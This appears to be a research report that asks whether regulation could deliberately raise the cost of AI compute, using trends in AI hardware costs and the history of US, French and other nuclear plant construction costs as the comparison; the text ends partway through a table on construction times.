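# Could regulation deliberately reverse the falling cost of AI compute?

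## What it means for AI compute to get cheaper, and what a reversal would be

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It includes specialized chips, memory, networking, the buildings that house this equipment and the electricity that powers it. AI compute gets cheaper every year, as many manufactured goods do when factories make more of them. Nuclear power plants in the United States are a well-known exception. They became several times more expensive as utilities built more of them, and regulation is one suspected cause. That history raises the question of whether a government could deliberately do something similar to AI compute, making frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) steadily more expensive to build and run.

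People use "the cost of AI" for at least four different quantities, and in 2026 they do not all move in the same direction.

### Four measures of cost

Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it as calculations per second per dollar. A chip's price is a poor guide to its price-performance. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sold its flagship P100 for $5,700 in 2016 and its flagship H100 for $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.

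Epoch AI measured the current trend by adding up the peak performance of the chips that companies bought in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 and dividing by what they paid. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, and the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by about a third each year (1 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 0.67). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 49% figure may overstate the trend because the period ends in the middle of this jump. Over the longer period since the early 2010s, Epoch AI puts the doubling time at about 2.5 years, or growth of about 32% a year.

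The 49% figure also depends on peak speeds from specification sheets and on the price of the chip module without the server around it. Real workloads can do better or worse. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times, because memory and communication between chips matter too.

The rental price is what a customer pays to use a chip for an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the H100's October rental price at $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and at a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. At $2.74, a chip rented around the clock would bring in about $24,000 a year, close to the $26,000 that Epoch AI uses as the H100's 2025 purchase price, though the owner must also pay for the server, the building and the power. When demand exceeds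 supply, owners can charge a scarcity premium on top of their costs, so rental prices could rise in 2026 without chips becoming harder to make.

The price of a given level of AI capability falls much faster than the price of hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimated how the cost of achieving a given score on standard tests changed between April 2024 and November 2025. For each of dozens of language models, the cost was the number of tokens (word fragments) processed multiplied by the lowest market price. Among models that offered the best value at their release, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year on a set of hard science questions and about 12 on competition mathematics. The central estimate for software tasks was also near 5, but it came from so few models that the data are also consistent with no decline. The paper's overall estimate is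 a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Only a modest part of the fall in cost comes from chips. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which have thin markups because anyone may host them, and removed the effect of a 30% yearly fall in hardware cost. The remaining fall was a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach a given result with less computation. A policy that acted only on hardware would not affect this larger part of the fall.

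Spending on frontier models is rising steeply. The same study found that the cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Spending can rise while prices fall. If the price of running a model falls tenfold but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best available result costs ten times as much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of the leading machines for training also grew, 1.9-fold a year, and reached an estimated $7 billion for the largest one in March 2025. Anthropic, a leading developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people find so many new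 uses for a cheaper resource that total spending on it rises.

Frontier models are expensive because developers are buying far more compute, even though each unit costs less. Their expense therefore doesn't mean that compute has followed the path of nuclear power. A reversal like nuclear power's would be a rise in the cost of supplying a given amount of computation, including the building and the electricity.

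### Learning curves that fall and rise

Economists often describe unit costs with a learning curve:

C = a·x^(−b)

Here C is the cost of the latest unit, x is the number of units produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls as x grows. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b).

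If the first unit costs $100 and b is 0.322, then 2^(−b) is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. The second unit costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. If b is instead −0.263, each doubling multiplies the cost by 1.20, so the learning rate is −20%. The second unit then costs $120, the fourth $144 and the eighth about $173. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs about $11 in the first case and about $619 in the second.

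Two of Epoch AI's figures imply a rough learning rate for AI chips. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If cumulative production doubles at the same pace, a cost that falls by a third a year falls by about 26% per doubling. This estimate is weak because it combines trends from slightly different periods, and it doesn't show whether production caused the fall. Some of the saving may come from practice in the factory, and some from research that would have gone ahead at lower volumes. A limit on production would slow only the part of the fall that depends on volume.

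### Where the money goes

Regulation can raise the cost of compute only through something that buyers pay for, and some of those things are far larger than others. Epoch AI modeled a typical American data center with one gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment, full of Nvidia's GB200 systems and running on grid electricity. It costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. To put the two on the same footing, Epoch AI converted the construction cost into a yearly charge that reflects the cost of capital and how long each part lasts. A dollar of servers or networking comes to 24 cents a year, and a dollar of building, which lasts much longer, to 13 cents. The total is about $8.5 billion a year. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026), published the separate items:

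| Item | Cost per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips and memory | $5.02 billion | 59% |
| Building and cooling | $1.39 billion | 16% |
| Networking | $1.17 billion | 14% |
| Electricity | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Taxes, maintenance, staff, water, land and substations | $0.34 billion | 4% |

On these figures, a rule that doubled the cost of the building would raise the yearly cost of compute by 16%. Doubling the electricity price would add 7%, and doubling the price of servers would add 59%. If servers and networking equipment lasted only three years, the yearly total would be about $13 billion, so retiring them early could raise costs by half even if chip prices stayed the same.

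Estimates of the construction cost differ, partly because they assume different hardware. The brokerage Bernstein estimates about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) gives $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Buildings make up a larger share of these up-front totals than of the yearly ones. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that they account for $2.2 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt site.

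In Bernstein's breakdown, the main processors (GPUs) account for 39% of construction spending, and Nvidia's gross profit accounts for roughly 29%. A large part of what buyers pay is therefore Nvidia's margin, which the company could in principle cut if a tax or rule pushed its prices up.

Memory's share of the cost has grown the most. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Chips sell for well above their component cost, so memory makes up a smaller share of what buyers pay. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that memory accounts for around 25% of the $7.8 million cost of a rack of Vera Rubin servers.

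### Three meanings of "reversal"

A policy could raise the cost of compute once, after which it falls as usual from the higher level. In the learning curve, this is a larger a with the same b. A one-time tax works this way, and so does a testing requirement whose cost stays a fixed share of the total. A policy could also slow the fall, either by weakening the effect of experience (a smaller b) or by holding back production (so that x grows more slowly). The third possibility, and the only one that matches what happened to American reactors, is that a policy could make the cost keep rising, so that each new unit of compute costs more than the last and b turns negative.

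The table shows how the cost of a unit of computation that costs $100 today would change over time. The first row uses Epoch AI's trend, and the other three are invented cases for comparison.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | $100 | $67 | $30 | $14 |
| Cost doubles once, then the fall resumes | $200 | $134 | $60 | $27 |
| Cost falls by only 10% a year | $100 | $90 | $73 | $59 |
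| Cost rises by 10% a year | $100 | $110 | $133 | $161 |

The ordinary fall in cost cancels the one-time doubling in 1.7 years. The slower fall causes no sudden increase, but within two and a half years it leaves buyers worse off than the doubling would. It is also the hardest of the three to notice, because compute keeps getting cheaper. A sustained rise requires the most from regulators. Just to hold the unit cost level against the current trend, they would have to add 49% in the first year, another 49% on top of that in the second, and so on for as long as the trend lasted.

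### Why anyone would want a reversal, and why others object

Much of the recent improvement in AI came from larger systems rather than from scientific breakthroughs, as Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) explains, and training computation has doubled every five to six months since 2010. Some abilities appeared abruptly as models grew. If harmful behavior appeared the same way, it would be hard to anticipate and control. People who want frontier AI to slow down hope that making compute more expensive would put more time between new models, so that each could be studied longer before the next.

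How much higher costs would slow AI progress probably depends on the task. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed, progress on the science questions was about half as fast. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. These findings are correlations from a period when no one was trying to make compute expensive, and they concern the cost of running models, not training them.

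One objection is that a higher price would affect who can use AI more than how fast it advances. Many consumers can use the best models today, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of running them keeps rising, access may concentrate among organizations with large budgets. Higher prices would also make outside scrutiny harder. Running a single software test on some models already costs thousands of dollars, a heavy burden for small academic groups. Others object to singling out AI. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, accepts that data centers put pressure on the electricity grid, but argues that governments should speed up grid connections for every kind of project, from hospitals to housing, instead of restricting one category of demand.

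## How US nuclear plants became more expensive, 1967–1987

American utilities paid about $700 per kilowatt of generating capacity for reactors they started building in 1966 or 1967, and about $3,100 for those they started in 1974 or 1975, in 1982 dollars and including interest. These figures come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's 1986 study *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. About three-quarters of the increase was in overnight construction cost, which excludes interest, so most of the extra money paid for more labor, materials and equipment.

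The study covered 75 reactors. The table compares the overnight costs utilities expected when construction started with the actual costs, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt.

| Construction start | Reactors | Expected cost | Actual cost | Expected months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
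| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

Eight of the reactors in the last two rows were still about 90% complete, so their "actual" figures are estimates made late in construction. Utilities raised their initial estimates from one group to the next, but actual costs rose faster. The earliest group cost about twice its initial estimate, and the 1974–75 group cost nearly four times its own.

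### Cheap orders, 1963–1970

The early prices were artificially low. Until 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power, subsidized small demonstration reactors that could not compete with coal. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy, which made it cheaper than a coal plant at that site. Under these turnkey contracts, the manufacturer designed and built the plant, got it licensed and paid for any cost overrun. Westinghouse offered similar prices.

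Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978) counts 13 turnkey plants ordered by mid-1966. The rough estimates it cites suggest that the two manufacturers spent about $2.3 billion on these plants and received about $1.25 billion. Because utilities reported only what they had paid, Montgomery and Quirk consider cost comparisons that start with the plants completed between 1968 and 1971 nearly worthless. The same problem affects any learning curve that starts with those plants.

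Orders jumped from 7 reactors in 1965 to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. By then the manufacturers were withdrawing their fixed prices. The new contracts were "cost-plus", so the utility paid whatever the plant turned out to cost. Utilities began to see their mistake only in the early 1970s, according to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*. They also had less reason than most companies to resist a high price, because state regulators let them recover their expenses from customers and earn a return on the money they invested. The Cato Institute's *Can Nuclear Power Compete* argues that this arrangement favored expensive plants.

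At the same time, utilities were ordering larger reactors because they expected them to cost less per kilowatt, as larger coal plants had. The typical size ordered rose from about 600 megawatts in the mid-1960s to 1,000 or more a decade later.

Neither the suppliers nor the AEC could keep up. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 12 months for utilities that applied in 1966 to 27 months for those that applied in 1968 and 38 months for those that applied in 1970. In 1970, a trade magazine reported delays from labor trouble at 28 plants, licensing at 25, late reactor vessels at 21 and public opposition at 16. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that bottlenecks like these caused most of the cost growth before 1970 and that opponents played only a minor part.

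### New rules, a new regulator and an accident

In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. It held that the AEC had to weigh the environmental effects of each plant itself, as the new National Environmental Policy Act required. Licensing almost stopped while the agency rewrote its rules. The decision affected 88 reactors that were then somewhere in permitting, construction or licensing, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

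Congress then abolished the AEC, and in January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating the industry, without the AEC's other job of promoting it. Two months later a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new rules on fire protection. The number of regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to design and build a plant, grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 by 1978.

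People in the industry call this a regulatory ratchet, because the agencies kept adding and tightening rules and seldom loosened them. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), part of an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, describes the effects on construction. A typical plant designed in 1971 needed about 2,000 feet of electric cable per megawatt, while eight plants due for completion in 1982–85 averaged about 5,000. To meet earthquake rules, builders replaced simple pipe supports costing hundreds of dollars with shock absorbers costing many thousands. Building a kilowatt of capacity took 3.5 hours of manual labor at a plant started in 1967 and 21.6 hours at the plants finishing in the early 1980s. Structural steel for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as the same steel for an ordinary building, almost entirely because of the inspection and paperwork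 needed to prove its quality.

Meanwhile the need for new plants shrank. Electricity demand had grown by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6% a year over the following decade. Reactor orders fell from 33 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, cancellations soon outnumbered new orders, and utilities placed their last orders in 1978. The market had collapsed well before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. After the accident, the NRC paused licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to plants already running or half built. By 1984 utilities had canceled or indefinitely deferred every reactor ordered since 1975, and the country would not start building another for decades.

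### How a change during construction raises cost

A backfit is a change that a regulator requires in a plant it has already approved. American licensing made backfits likely because it had two stages. A utility could get a construction permit with a basic safety analysis and an unfinished design, but it had to apply for an operating license when the plant was nearly done, and the rules could change several times in between.

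Suppose a new fire rule requires a plant's backup control cables to run through a different room from the main ones, and the builders have already installed both. Engineers first establish what is in place. They draw a new route, which may cross a pipe or a steel beam, so other engineers redesign the pipe or check whether the beam can take a hole. Someone reviews and approves each new drawing. On site, one crew removes finished work while others that need the same room stop, or work elsewhere and come back later. Equipment now arrives in the wrong order. Inspectors examine and document the new work. Meanwhile, the utility pays interest on everything it has built so far, and the longer the job takes, the more likely regulators are to issue another rule before the plant opens.

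A large site could employ 5,000 construction workers, so waiting was expensive. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites a 1980 study which found that craft workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week because tools or materials were missing, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Backfits directly explain the redone work and probably much of the crowding. Missing tools are more likely a sign of poor management, though constant changes of plan would also make supplies harder to manage.

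Delay alone raises a plant's real cost much less than its reported cost. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated the effect for a hypothetical plant whose design never changes, assuming 7% inflation, a 12% interest rate and nuclear component prices that rise two percentage points faster than inflation. Interest and price increases add 30% to the overnight cost in constant dollars if construction takes 8 years and 48% if it takes 12, so four years of delay make the plant about 14% more expensive (1.48 ÷ 1.30). In the dollars that the utility reports to the public, they add 123% and 233%, mostly because of ordinary inflation.

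Inflation probably also explains why accounts of the period disagree about how much of the cost was interest. A common figure is about 65% of the total cost for plants started in the mid-1970s. In the Energy Information Administration's constant-dollar figures, interest and above-inflation price increases together were only about a quarter of the total.

### Where the extra money went

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the cost increase. It first compares the overnight costs of 107 American plants with the total capacity the industry had built, and finds a learning rate of −115%, meaning that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost of a new plant by 2.15 (b is about −1.1 in the learning-curve formula).

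Costs rose even within standard reactor designs, so the industry's switching to new and more complicated ones does not fully explain the increase. The researchers looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, the point after which an international guideline predicts savings of 6% per doubling. Costs rose in all four, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

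These results do not mean that practice made builders worse, because capacity, plant size and the number of rules all grew over the same years, and a learning curve cannot separate their effects. The curve may also look steeper than it was because turnkey prices understated the cost of early plants. Plants that shared a reactor design often differed in everything around the reactor.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then broke down the increase using a Department of Energy database, which had 61 separate cost items for one type of Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase, although the reactor design stayed the same. That 72% includes both engineers redesigning a pipe to satisfy a new rule and supervisors trying to rescue a badly planned site, so it doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone,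 as is sometimes assumed. The 1988 edition of the database lists many causes, including multiplying rules and the owners' reactions to them, rework, inflexible quality requirements, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

To get closer to the causes, the researchers studied one structure in detail: the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They chose it partly because they could take its dimensions from published drawings. For each material, they calculated the direct cost per watt as

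(V ÷ Q) × (f·p + w ÷ v)

Here V is the volume of the structure, Q is the plant's electrical output, f is the share of the volume that the material fills, p is the material's price, w is the hourly wage and v is the volume a worker installs per hour. If workers install material half as fast, labor cost per unit of volume doubles, even if the design and wage stay the same.

Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%, even though the plant design stayed the same. Productivity in nuclear construction generally declined five to six times as fast as in the rest of the construction industry, with an especially sharp drop between 1979 and 1980.

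The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and 80% of that rise came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the total rise to safety oversight that interfered with work on site, roughly 40% to other problems on site, and the remaining 30% to research and development, which includes the redesign.

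The researchers made this division by judgment, using patents, journal articles and worker surveys to decide which causes lay behind each change. They counted a redesign made partly for safety as research and development, and a crew demoralized by constant rule changes as an ordinary site problem, so regulation's full effect on the building could well exceed 30%. But the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of the whole plant in 1976 and 1987. The study does not support the Institute for Progress's claim that 30% is a minimum for entire plants between 1976 and 1988.

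### How much of the rise came from regulation

People who have examined this history disagree about whether regulation was the main cause of rising costs, though few deny that it contributed. The Breakthrough Institute argues in *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that it was the main cause, because costs jumped after each of the two major revisions of the rules. Reactors completed under the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs cost about 25% more than earlier ones and took over two years longer to build. Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, according to *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected data on 349 reactors.

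Others attribute more of the cost to regulation. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant after adjusting for inflation. Jack Devanney, who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), estimates that better regulation would cut the cost of nuclear electricity from $70 to $120 per megawatt-hour down to $30 to $40, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power.

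The 2.8-fold jump is weaker evidence than it looks. Plants that finished late include a disproportionate number of projects that were already in trouble, so the Office of Technology Assessment prefers to group plants by when they started. The Institute for Progress also cites an estimate that the requirements that followed the accident would have added only about 10% to labor costs and 15% to material costs at a new plant. If the accident did nearly triple the cost of unfinished plants, most of the increase came from changing them partway through construction rather than from the new equipment itself. High interest rates and falling demand affected the same plants in the same years.

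A fairer test is to compare plants that the same company built to nearly the same design. Florida Power & Light's second St. Lucie reactor, finished in 1983, cost about 50% more than the first, finished in 1976. The Office of Technology Assessment expected Commonwealth Edison's two Byron reactors, due in the mid-1980s, to cost about 90% more than its Zion reactors from 1973 and 1974. Each company had intended its newer reactors to match the older ones except for regulatory changes and some improvements in construction management. So regulation probably raised the cost of these plants substantially, though other changes over the decade, such as in labor productivity, also affected it.

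The first evidence for the opposing case is that costs varied widely among plants built under the same national rules. Shoreham, on Long Island, was expected to cost $3,500 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, while Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina, from the same generation, cost $840. Plants in the Northeast cost 30–40% more than elsewhere, which explains some of the gap. Experience explains more, since each site where a utility had already built reduced the cost of the next by 8–10%. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction had overnight costs about 35% lower than those that hired an outside manager. Their costs also fell with experience, while costs under outside contractors did not.

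Larger reactors also cost more per kilowatt. With construction time held constant, a plant 25% larger cost 12% less per kilowatt. But it took 18% longer to build, and the longer schedule was associated with a 22% higher cost. Together, the two effects imply a cost per kilowatt about 7% higher (0.88 × 1.22 ≈ 1.07).

Many writers blame the lack of a standard design for the rising costs. The United States had more than 60 nuclear utilities, four reactor manufacturers and over ten engineering firms, so lessons from one project rarely reached the next. Pielke ranks this variety among the main causes, though behind rule changes during construction. The Breakthrough Institute replies that American utilities did build many copies of a few basic reactors. Costs rose within all four standard designs, which supports that reply but doesn't settle the matter, because the plants around those reactors were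 far from identical.

Costs were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident, which is one reason to doubt that the accident explains the whole increase. *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007), which covers 99 reactors, is often cited as evidence of this earlier rise. The earlier rise is weaker evidence against regulation in general as a cause, because rules were multiplying throughout the 1970s.

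Weak demand clearly cut orders for new plants, but it seems to have had a smaller effect on construction times. Some utilities slowed construction on purpose because they no longer needed the electricity. Plants with permits from 1971 to 1974 took about 120 months to build on average, and those without major deliberate delays took only about 10 months less than the others.

Coal plants provide a rough comparison group, since they were built amid the same inflation, in the same labor market and under the same utility managers. In constant dollars, the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled between 1971 and the 1980s, while that of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold. Part of the increase in nuclear costs was therefore not specific to nuclear power. But coal plants also faced tighter pollution rules, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without regulation.

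Some of these causes are easier to separate statistically than others. Researchers can directly compare plants that were started in the same year but differ in size, location or management. The effect of national rules is harder to isolate because they changed for every plant at once, while nearly everything else was changing too. The Energy Information Administration tried two proxies for the amount of regulation, a weighted count of rules and the nuclear industry's total capacity, but neither predicted cost better than the calendar year did. With other factors held constant, overnight cost rose by about 9% for each later year of construction start, but that figure combines the effects of new rules and whatever the industry had learned. For changes made during construction, the agency concluded that it could not distinguish regulatory causes from managerial ones. Doing so would require a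 detailed history of each plant.

Even with perfect data, it might not be possible to assign regulation a single share of the cost increase, because the causes multiplied one another. If new rules double the work and poor management doubles the hours per task, the plant costs four times as much. Removing either problem would halve the cost, so each could be blamed for half of the final cost or two-thirds of the increase. A utility like Duke Power could cope with new rules that ruined a less experienced one. Regulation was very likely one of the largest causes, and changes during construction were probably its most expensive form, but no one has shown that it caused a particular percentage of the increase.

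### Whether anyone intended it

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined nuclear power as an example of a technology that societies held back. It suggested two explanations for the rise in American costs. The NRC may have had no incentive to see plants built, or opponents of nuclear power may have deliberately driven costs up. AI Impacts did not choose between them, because that would require knowing the motives of individual officials in the 1960s and 1970s.

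The available evidence suggests that the regulators' aim was safety. The AEC existed partly to promote nuclear power and had paid for the first reactors, so it had little reason to make them too expensive to compete. Many of its new rules followed real discoveries. Engineers had not considered earthquakes in reactor design until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and they had badly underestimated the chance of a meltdown. The Institute for Progress thinks the agencies deliberately tightened rules to minimize radiation exposure, but this doesn't mean they wanted higher costs. The principle behind those rules, that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", applies in every country, including France, where costs rose far more slowly.

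Public pressure also made the rules hard to loosen. When the NRC later tried to exempt materials with very low radioactivity from its controls, protesters demanded that the commissioners resign or face criminal charges, and the agency dropped the plan. Officials could have good reasons to keep a requirement even if they never meant to make reactors expensive.

The judges in the Calvert Cliffs case were enforcing a statute that covered federal agencies in general. Their decision greatly affected reactors, but it required the AEC to consider environmental harm and set no target for the cost of a plant.

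The evidence of intent to raise costs is stronger for opponents outside government. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that after 1970 costs grew mainly because of changes these groups won in the licensing system, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. Some critics welcomed the higher costs. Komanoff, an energy analyst who documented the increase, recalls citing it in a magazine article after Three Mile Island to argue that efficiency and renewable energy would undermine the nuclear industry. But he was reporting an increase that had already happened, and wanting the industry to fail does not prove that critics planned to raise its costs.

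Opponents tried to stop the Shoreham plant outright. A former NRC project manager recalls, in a comment on Pielke's article, that the county government and New York's governor refused to help plan for an emergency evacuation. The utility finished the reactor anyway, but it never ran above 5% of full power. During construction, a research institute for state utility regulators had forecast that the plant would cost at least five times the first estimate (NRRI 1980).

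## France, South Korea and China: different cost paths for similar reactors

American data alone cannot isolate the effect of regulation. Other countries offer a partial test because they built closely related reactors with different regulators, builders and markets. France built most of its reactors under license from Westinghouse, China based its own design on French technology, and South Korea began by importing reactors.

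Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that the overnight construction costs of nuclear reactors rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. Costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

The trend within each country is more reliable than the gap between countries. Liu and colleagues converted all costs to 2020 values, but exchange rates and inflation can still distort a direct comparison. They assembled the Chinese figures from many public sources, which outsiders have had little chance to audit. China's early reactors were also expensive imports, so its costs had more room to fall.

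Even the American increase depends on which plants one compares. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) puts it at sevenfold between the first reactor and the last. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (2013) reports a nearly fourteenfold increase between Turkey Point 3 in Florida, finished in 1972, and Shoreham. France's increase was much smaller by every available estimate.

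### How much French costs rose

France had much of what American builders lacked. Its state utility, EDF, ordered all 58 reactors in six series and managed the construction itself. Marcel Boiteux, who led EDF for much of this period, recalled that when an engineer proposed an improvement, EDF saved it for the next series instead of changing the current one. American utilities could not defer backfits in this way. French reactors took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 for a sample of American reactors (Grubler 2009, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*).

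Costs rose anyway, though for years nobody outside the program could tell by how much. Grubler made the first estimate using a government report from 2000, which gave EDF's total construction spending for each year but no costs for individual reactors. He divided each year's spending among the reactors then under construction, assuming that spending on each one peaked partway through construction. In his best estimate, the cost per kilowatt rose to roughly 3.5 times its initial level, from about 4,200 francs in 1974 to 14,500 for the last four reactors, in 1998 prices. Across 24 combinations of data and assumptions, the final cost ranged from 3 to 4.2 times the initial cost.

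In 2012 France's national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published what each pair of reactors had cost. Using these figures, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that Grubler's estimates were about right for the early reactors and far too high for the late ones. Costs rose by 3.76% a year instead of 8.97%, and the last pair, at Civaux, cost 1.5 times as much as the first. Ending the comparison at Civaux makes the increase look smaller, because the other pair of the same design, at Chooz, cost nearly twice as much as the first.

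Averaging the audited costs by series shows when the increases came. Costs are in 2010 euros per kilowatt, and the construction times are Grubler's.

| Series | Construction period | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Average cost | Average months to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 1971–79 | 6 | 900 | €874 | 63 |
| CP1 | 1974–85 | 18 | 900 | €1,066 | 65 |
| CP2 | 1976–87 | 10 | 900 | €1,124 | 67 |
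| P4 | 1977–86 | 8 | 1,300 | €1,276 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1979–93 | 12 | 1,300 | €1,219 | 90 |
| N4 | 1984–99 | 4 | 1,450 | €1,443 | 126 |

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs, which would raise the overnight total from €73 billion to €83 billion. If these costs were spread evenly across the reactors, including them would raise the level of costs without changing the trend. The trend would change only if later reactors needed more of this money than earlier ones.

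Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel obtained the missing engineering costs from EDF and found that costs rose 2.4 times, from €920 per kilowatt at Tricastin 3 and 4 to €2,200 at Chooz. But the 2012 paper lists the same Tricastin reactors at €1,247, which is hard to explain if the newer data include more costs. French costs probably rose between 1.5 and 3.5 times, and the lower half of that range fits the audited data better.

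Grubler blames the increase mainly on EDF abandoning its own method. The company moved to larger reactors, replaced Westinghouse features with French ones and finally adopted an entirely French design, the N4, which had serious technical problems. As demand fell short of forecasts after 1981, it also stretched out construction to keep its suppliers and their skilled workers employed. He thinks better safety features contributed little.

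Escobar Rangel and Lévêque give safety more weight, because reactors with fewer unplanned outages and emergency shutdowns had cost more to build. But their evidence on causes is thin. They had only 29 pairs of reactors, and EDF's reactors became larger, slower to build and more numerous at the same time. Their statistical method combines these trends into a single factor, so it can't show which of them raised costs. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the audited cost rose 22% between the first two series, both of 900-megawatt reactors.

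### What repeating a design saves

French and American data together give a better test of standardization because the two countries differed so much in how often they repeated a design. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel combined 128 observations from both. Cost and construction time affect each other, because delay adds cost but a utility can also pay extra to finish sooner. To account for this, the researchers used expected growth in electricity demand to predict construction time, assuming that demand affects how urgently a utility wants a plant but does not directly affect what it costs to build.

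They conclude that the second reactor of a given model costs 12.4% less than the first if the same firm manages construction. This probably overstates the saving, because their underlying estimate is that 1% more experience lowers cost by 0.124%, which implies a saving of about 8% each time experience doubles. Experience with the same model at other firms brought no significant saving, and neither did a firm's experience with other models. The knowledge seems to have stayed with the engineers who had done the job before, and it didn't transfer well to a different reactor.

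Design changes, by contrast, raised costs. When a country had a greater variety of models under construction, each reactor took longer to build, and a 1% longer construction time raised overnight cost by about 1.9%. A larger national stock of nuclear patents was also associated with higher costs, whereas innovation lowers costs in most energy technologies. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that nuclear inventors were mostly working on safety.

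They then looked at construction times in six countries. The uniformity index in the table is the sum of each model's squared share of the reactors under construction, so it equals 1 when all the reactors are the same model.

| Country | Average years to build | Average uniformity index |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.1 | 0.34 |
| South Korea | 4.9 | 0.67 |
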